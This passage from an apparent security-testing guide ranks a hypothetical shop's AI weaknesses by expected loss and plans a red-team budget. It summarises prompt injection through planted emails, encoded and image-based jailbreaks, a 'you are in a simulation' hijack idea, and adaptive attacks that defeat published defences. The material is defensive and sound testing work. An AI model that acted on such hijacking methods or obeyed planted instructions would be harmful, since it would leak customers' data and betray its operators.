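W3's rank depends heavily on how often planted emails work. If the success rate is 0.1% instead of 1%, the chance of a leak falls to about 2% and the expected loss to about $6,000, which puts W3 below W4. A difference that large is quite possible, since published success rates for prompt injection vary at least that much between models and tests.

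The number of planted emails matters just as much. If the shop searched last year's mail and concluded that it receives only three a year, W3's expected loss would be $750 a month, the lowest of the five. But a search can miss well-disguised injections, so the shop has reason to keep W3 near the top until it has tested the assistant. Testing would at least replace the guessed success rate with a measured one.

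W2's first-place ranking is more secure. If only one scan in 1,000 led to a break-in, the expected loss would still be about $130,000. The success rate would have to fall by a factor of about 26 before W2 dropped below W3.

Two other assumptions could more easily change W2's rank. The first is that a break-in would cost $500,000. The shop keeps no customer data on the trial server, so a loss that large is likely only if intruders can use the keys stored there to reach other systems. The shop can check this by looking at which keys are on the server. If a break-in cost $50,000, W2's expected loss would be $47,500, slightly less than W3's. The second assumption is that the scans are independent. If they all come from ten programs, each of which either always works or never does, the chance of a break-in is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and W2 again falls just below W3.

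The shop counted only dishonest administrators for W5. Suppose there is also a 5% chance each month that someone steals one of the six administrator accounts and tries to misuse it. With the same 90% success rate, this adds $13,500 a month and brings W5 to about $15,000, above W4.

A 5% chance may be too high. The shop previously put each employee's monthly chance of losing a login to a thief at 1 in 200, which gives about 3% for six administrators. Even if every thief tried to misuse the account, W5 would then cost about $9,600, just below W4. The gap is too small to settle their order by argument, but W5's rank depends much more on how well administrators protect their logins than on whether they are honest.

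### False precision and double counting

The shop's spreadsheet gives W3's expected loss as $54,628, but the last three digits aren't meaningful. OWASP advises that a rating of low, medium or high is usually precise enough for likelihood.

The shop can estimate how rough its figures are. W1's expected loss depends on four guesses: how many visitors try, how many attempts each makes, how often they succeed and how much a success costs. If each guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of about four. W1's expected loss, estimated at $4,000, could then easily be anywhere from $1,000 to $16,000. W4's estimate of $10,000 depends on four similar guesses, so its range is $2,500 to $40,000. These ranges overlap so much that the shop has little reason to insist on putting W4 before W1. W2's expected loss is more than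 100 times W1's, so errors of this size would not reverse their order.

It is easy to count access twice. The shop has already allowed for W4's login by assuming that only ten of its 50,000 customers will try to see someone else's order. If a tester then divides W4's expected loss by three because a login cuts exploitation by roughly that factor, W4 wrongly falls to about $3,300, below W1. Some definitions of risk can make this mistake more likely. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, for example, list exposure as a part of risk alongside likelihood, but a tester who estimates likelihood properly has already included exposure.

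Nagaraja and Bahsi avoid this by separating measures that make a weakness harder to reach, measures that make it harder to exploit once reached, and measures that limit the damage. In the shop's calculation, a login should change only the number of attempts, a more resistant model only the success rate, and tighter limits on what the assistant can read only the cost. If one measure seems to change two of these numbers, the tester should ask whether it has two separate effects.

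The shop can also overstate its total losses by counting the same harm under two weaknesses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the trial server holds an administrator's key and that an intruder would use it to change the order agent's instructions. This route from W2 to W5 adds about $26,000 a month. Counting that amount only under W2 makes more sense, because closing the server would remove the route.

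Leaving the route out altogether would also be a mistake. A tester who relied on CISA's four questions could easily overlook it, because none of them covers whether the affected machine holds keys to other systems.

### Rare and very large losses

Ranked by expected loss, 80 abusive replies that cost $4,000 in total are worse than a 0.54% monthly chance of losing $300,000. A large company could reasonably use this ranking, because it can absorb either loss. A small shop might not survive the larger one, which has about a 6% chance of happening over a year.

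Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, argue that fixed scores based on likelihood and impact give a misleading sense of stability and underestimate the chance of catastrophic failure. Their method for scoring AI risks uses an exponential function, so that the score rises faster than the size of the loss. A simple version for the shop is:

Weighted loss = average number of losses × s × (e^(L ÷ s) − 1)

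Here L is the cost of one loss and s is roughly the size at which a loss becomes hard to bear. The result is almost the same as the ordinary expected loss when L is much smaller than s, and much higher when L is several times larger than s. With s at $100,000, W1 stays at about $4,000, W4 rises slightly to about $11,000, and W5 rises from $1,600 to about $10,300, which puts it well above W1 and almost level with W4. With s at $1 million, W5 rises only to about $1,900 and stays last.

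Muhammad and colleagues also use Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many possible outcomes at random. The shop could simulate thousands of months, deciding at random whether each attack succeeds, and look at the worst months as well as the average. If it had already fixed W2 and W3, its average loss from the other three weaknesses would be about $15,600 a month, but about one month in 185 would cost more than $300,000.

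Simulation doesn't make the inputs more accurate. If the 0.1% chance that an administrator turns dishonest is a guess, the results still depend on that guess after ten thousand simulated months. The shop's testers can do the arithmetic, but its owners should choose s, because they know how large a loss the business could survive.

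## Dividing the testing effort and revising it after release

The shop's open trial server (W2) accounts for about 87% of its expected losses. If the shop divided its testing time in proportion to expected losses, it would spend about 87% of that time on a server it can take off the internet within hours. The shop therefore needs to fix weaknesses in a different order from the one in which it tests them.

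### What to fix before testing

A test is worth paying for if the result could change what the shop does. No result would justify leaving the trial server open, so the shop should close it at once and check for signs of a break-in. The shop estimates that an open server has a 95% chance of being broken into each month, so one that has been online for several weeks has probably been broken into already.

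The order agent (W4) also has a known fix, which is to make the lookup tool return only the current customer's orders. This might take a programmer a day. Testing the agent before the fix would mostly measure a flaw the shop is about to remove, so the shop should make the change and then test whether it works.

The best fix for the email assistant (W3) depends on how often planted emails work, which the shop doesn't know. Suppose that paying employees to approve every reply would cost $10,000 a month and stop four out of five leaks. If 1% of planted emails work, approval cuts the expected loss from about $55,000 a month to $12,000, which is well worth the $10,000. If only 0.1% work, approval saves less than $5,000 a month and isn't worth the cost. Testing is most valuable here because the success rate is uncertain and a leak would be expensive. The shop should require approval until it has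 the results, since a month of approvals costs far less than one leak.

### Testing from each access level

Testers should start with only what the attacker they are imitating would have. If an administrator tests the order agent and sees every order, nobody can tell whether the agent has a flaw or gives administrators more access than other users.

| What the tester starts with | What the tester tries |
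|---|---|
| A web browser and no account | Jailbreaking the public assistant (W1) and finding the trial server or others like it (W2) |
| An outside email address | Planting instructions for the email assistant (W3) |
| Two customer accounts, registered as a stranger would | Using one account to see the other's orders (W4) |
| An ordinary staff account | Misusing the email assistant (W3) and opening administrators' settings (W5) |
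| An administrator account | Changing the order agent's instructions without a colleague noticing (W5) |

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly match types of attacker to typical attacks. They separate users who simply send prompts from those who send many and learn from the replies, although both may have the same access. The shop likewise needs to test each row with both copied and adaptive attacks.

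Their list also includes people who tamper with software before a company installs it, as happened to LiteLLM. Testers can't imitate that attacker with a test account, but they can check whether the shop verifies where its AI tools and updates come from.

Tests of W3 and W4 should use a copy of the system that holds only invented customer records. Otherwise a successful test could send a real customer's address to the tester.

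### Replaying public attacks

Testers should try public jailbreaks and prompt injections first because doing so takes little effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe PyRIT, a free Microsoft tool that can send a set of prompts to a system, rewrite them in other forms and score the replies. Once set up, it can run overnight.

Testers can leave out attacks that the model is too limited to understand. Larger models can often read instructions in base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits, but smaller ones may not be able to. Bullwinkel and colleagues think using encoded attacks on these smaller models would probably waste resources. The shop has moved its public assistant to a cheaper model, so testers could send it one harmless encoded message and drop these attacks if it can't read the message.

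Each remaining prompt needs several tries. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. When the researchers reran some of the successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. If a prompt works half the time, a single try will miss it half the time, but five independent tries will all miss it only about 3% of the time.

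Withstanding public attacks is less reassuring than it seems, because published attacks often no longer work on the best models. The competition produced 8,648 successful attacks, of which Dziemian and colleagues released 95 that had worked on Qwen, a model anyone can download, but had not transferred to any of the closed commercial models. A shop that replayed those 95 against one of the same closed models should expect almost no successes, however vulnerable its assistant was. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which introduces an automated attacker, similarly reports that OpenAI's latest models have "saturated" common robustness tests, so those tests now reveal little about them.

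### How many attempts are enough

If testers make n attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. The last column of the table applies this bound to the 20 planted emails the shop expects each month.

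| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 emails at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 86% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

If all n attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, so the 200 failed injections that VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5%. One success raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a test with one success in 3,000 attempts still gives a bound of about 0.16%.

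The number of attempts the shop needs depends on the decision it has to make. W3 has a lower expected loss than W4 only if fewer than about 0.17% of planted emails work. To show that the rate is that low, the shop would need roughly 1,800 attempts without a success (3 ÷ 0.0017), which an automated tool could make in five hours at ten seconds each. W1 needs far fewer attempts because visitors already succeed about 2% of the time, so 300 attempts would produce about six successes.

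These calculations assume that attempts are independent. Suppose the 3,000 attempts consist of 30 wordings, each tried 100 times. If every wording either always works or never does, the testers have really made 30 attempts, and the bound is 10%. For cases in between, survey statisticians use an approximate formula for the effective number of attempts:

Effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tries per wording and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m at 100 and ρ at 0.1, the 3,000 attempts count as about 275 independent ones, and the bound is 1.1%. Testers can't estimate ρ when every attempt failed, so they have to guess it from other attacks that sometimes worked.

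Counts of successful attacks have the same problem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, warns that a higher count may be one attack repeated. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues deleted exact copies but kept attacks that differed by a few words. One participant wrote 63 successful submissions with nearly the same text, which told the model it was in a simulation. These are better evidence of one dangerous idea than of 63 separate weaknesses. The idea worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

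Even 3,000 independent attempts bound the success rate only for attacks like those the testers tried. If all the attempts came from public lists, the shop has learned very little about how often a new attack written for its email assistant would succeed.

### Simple attacks and adaptive attacks

How much this matters depends on what real attackers do, and experienced testers disagree about where to put the effort.

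Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend concentrating on simple methods and on the whole system around the model. They draw on more than 80 operations covering over 100 Microsoft products by October 2024. In one, a model usually refused to give illegal advice when testers asked in text, but often complied when they put the instructions on an image. In another, an AI video service used an outdated video program that a malicious video file could exploit to reach internal systems, without any attack on the model.

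The phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues dates from 2022, when many researchers computed gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect a model's output. This takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which most companies don't give outsiders. Real attackers had easier options, such as stretching a logo.

The 2022 study is now mainly of historical interest because it concerned programs that recognise fake web pages, and AI tools can now adapt an attack for someone who lacks the skill. Microsoft's results are more relevant, but they show which methods worked for professional testers, not how often outsiders try them. Some simple methods also now rarely work on the best models. The fixed disguises in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* succeeded at most 0.17% of the time.

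Other researchers argue that testing with fixed lists of attacks makes systems look much safer than they are. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an early demonstration in January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on simulated office work. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

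CAISI also tried five harmful goals 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% on a single try to 80%. If every goal had a 57% chance on each independent try, nearly all would have succeeded within 25, so some goals evidently remained difficult despite the repeated tries. CAISI therefore advises looking at each goal separately. An average also hides differences in harm, since an agent that sends a harmless email to a stranger does much less damage than one that sends out the user's files.

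The model in those tests is long out of date, but later work found the same pattern. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones.

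For the automated searches, these percentages show how often the attacker found at least one working text within 800 tries. They are not success rates per attempt, so the shop can't multiply them by the number of emails it receives. For example, the search succeeded in 89% of scenarios against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by a defence called MELON. In the one scenario that people also attacked, at most 0.4% of their submissions worked against the same combination. These results are compatible because an attacker who fails on nearly every attempt can still succeed after many tries.

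Supporters of simple tests can reply that real attackers seldom get 800 tries. Some of the search tools also received a detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a real system wouldn't reveal. Anthropic says of its own adaptive tests that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Dziemian and colleagues describe their competition as more permissive than real life, because participants could read the agent's conversation before writing their attack. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks.

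However, attackers can practise on other systems. CAISI's new attacks also worked in travel, messaging and banking settings they were not designed for. In the competition, the 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. An attacker could therefore perfect an email on one model and send it to the shop once. Attackers may not need to know which defence they face, since the search beat MELON on one model 76% of the time without that information and 95% with it.

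The disagreement matters more for some of the shop's weaknesses than for others. For W3, suppose 19 of the 20 emails planted each month are copies of public injections that each work 0.1% of the time, and the other is written by a skilled attacker and has a 20% chance of working. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁹ × 0.8, or about 21.5%, and almost all of it comes from the skilled attacker's email. If the shop tested only with public injections, it would measure the 0.1% rate and estimate the expected loss at about $6,000 a month instead of about $65,000. It would then wrongly rank W3 below W4.

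Copied attacks matter more than adaptive ones for the public assistant. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 monthly attempts on W1 are adaptive and half of them succeed, while the other 3,960 use copied prompts and succeed 2% of the time. The copied prompts then produce about 79 abusive replies a month and the adaptive attempts produce 20. Each reply costs the same $50, so testing with public prompts covers the attacks that cause most of the loss.

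The shop should therefore follow Microsoft's advice for W1 and give most of its skilled testing time to W3. Redesigning the email assistant may also make part of this decision unnecessary. Nasr and colleagues excluded defences in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because planted instructions can't change the plan and most of the attacks would have been bound to fail. Such designs suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. But an assistant that can't open customer files while it handles a stranger's email is safer than one that can, even if the second has withstood 3,000 attacks.

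### What to record

If testers report only that they tried to hijack the email assistant and failed, readers learn little because they can't tell whether the testers spent ten minutes or ten days on it. For each goal, testers should report their starting access, skill level, number of attempts, time spent and success rate. They should also separate copied attacks from adaptive ones and count the distinct ideas behind the attacks.

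A useful entry for W3 might read: "Two testers with experience of prompt injection spent 30 hours testing from an outside email address, without an account. They made 360 adaptive attempts using 25 different ideas. Two ideas worked, in 4 of 40 repeated tries. The assistant sent an invented customer's phone number to the tester." Someone could use this entry to correct the ranking, and another tester could repeat the attempts after a fix.

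Bullwinkel and colleagues also record the weakness that made an attack possible, its impact, and the person the testers were imitating, who need not be an attacker. A shop has a worse problem if an ordinary customer can see someone else's order by asking a clumsy question than if seeing it takes a week of effort.

The report also has to identify the exact system tested, including the model version, standing instructions, tools and permissions. The model's name may not be enough. In Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Claude Fable 5.1, a safety classifier passed 23% of the runs to an older model, Opus 4.8, so testers who recorded only "Fable 5.1" would have attributed some of Opus 4.8's results to the wrong model.

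Automatic scoring can badly distort the success rate. In the study of three Claude models, five judging models checked the successes flagged by a faster scoring program. They confirmed 94% in one set of attacks but only 15.5% in another. They didn't check the attempts marked as failures, so any successes the program missed stayed uncounted. Testers should read every reported success and a random sample of the failures.

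### Dividing 100 hours

Suppose the shop can pay for 100 hours of testing. It has closed the trial server and corrected the order agent's lookup tool, and programmers' time comes from a separate budget. A reasonable division would be:

| Weakness | Hours | Work |
|---|---|---|
| W3: staff email assistant | 48 | Build a copy with invented customers (6), replay public injections (6), develop new ones (30), and see whether employees catch harmful replies (6) |
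| W4: another customer's order | 14 | Check the fix with two accounts, then send requests directly to the server behind the chat page |
| W2: agent-building server | 10 | Confirm from outside that it is closed, look for other forgotten servers, and find out what its keys could open |
| W5: changed instructions | 10 | Imitate a thief with an administrator's password and see what stops them or raises an alarm |
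| W1: abusive text from the public chat | 8 | Replay public jailbreaks, read the replies, and practise switching the assistant off |
| Reserve | 10 | Retest whatever the shop has fixed |

With W2 closed, W3 accounts for more than three-quarters of the remaining expected loss. It gets less than half of the hours because each additional hour of testing helps less. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search usually made little further progress after 100 to 200 tries. If each handmade attempt takes five minutes, testers can make 360 attempts on W3 in 30 hours. If all of them fail, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.8%, which is still too high to rank W3 below W4. The testers should therefore also use a tool to generate variations of their most promising ideas, until they have made about 1,800 attempts.

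Two or three people should share the 30 hours, because a shop that hires only one tester can't count on getting a strong one. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each scenario, while the search succeeded on 69% of them, but the group often included hundreds of people. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

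W5 gets more time than its expected loss of $1,600 a month would justify, because stolen logins could raise that to as much as $15,000. Testers can learn a lot about this risk in a day by checking whether a password alone is enough to log in and whether anyone notices a change to the instructions. W1 gets the least time because the shop already roughly knows the success rate and each success does little harm.

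Most of the hours for W2 go to looking for what the shop doesn't yet know about. An employee who set up one forgotten server may have set up another, and a key from the first may still give access to something important.

The shop shouldn't follow the plan rigidly. If a planted email works on the first morning, the testers should repeat it enough times to estimate its success rate, then pause until the shop has changed the assistant. Finding ten more ways to attack a version that is about to be replaced would waste most of the 30 hours. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this alternation of attacks and repairs a "break-fix cycle" and warn that a repair can introduce new risks. The reserve covers at least one more round of testing.

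### Signs that the ranking is out of date

The ranking describes the shop's systems on the day of the estimate. Some changes should trigger a new estimate immediately, most obviously opening a staff tool to the public. If the shop let customers write to the email assistant through a form on its website, the number of planted messages might rise from 20 a month to 200. At a success rate of 1%, the monthly chance of a leak would rise from 18% to 87%, even though the assistant itself had not changed.

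New permissions can matter as much as new users. If the shop gave the public assistant a refund tool and each successful jailbreak then cost $200 instead of $50, the expected loss from W1 would rise from $4,000 to $16,000 a month and exceed the loss from W4. Before a new tool or data source goes live, whoever approves it should have to say which weakness it affects.

A new model also needs retesting, because it may resist some attacks better than its predecessor and others worse, as Fable 5.1 did.

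The attacks change too. In July, Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's general test. Anthropic's September report gives 4.8% for the same model, after Gray Swan's scenarios and attacks were expanded with newer competition results. Other changes to the test may explain part of the rise, but a model can evidently score worse on an updated test without becoming less safe.

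The most urgent case for the shop is a published attack on software it uses, which the testers should try the same day. The rise in Google's counts of malicious injections is less urgent, but it suggests that the estimate of 20 planted emails a month may soon be too low.

The shop can also use its own logs to tell when an estimate is wrong. It expects an average of 0.5 leaked orders a month through W4. If that estimate is right and leaks are independent, two or more orders would leak in about 9% of months, so two are not alarming. Four or more would leak in only about 0.2% of months, so four would be strong evidence that the estimate is too low. The staff should first check whether one customer caused all four, since those leaks wouldn't be independent. Either way, they should find out how each customer got past the repaired lookup tool.

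A log with no alerts is harder to interpret, because the filter may be missing attacks. Each month, the shop can repeat its test with a harmless planted email, worded differently each time, and check whether an alert appears.
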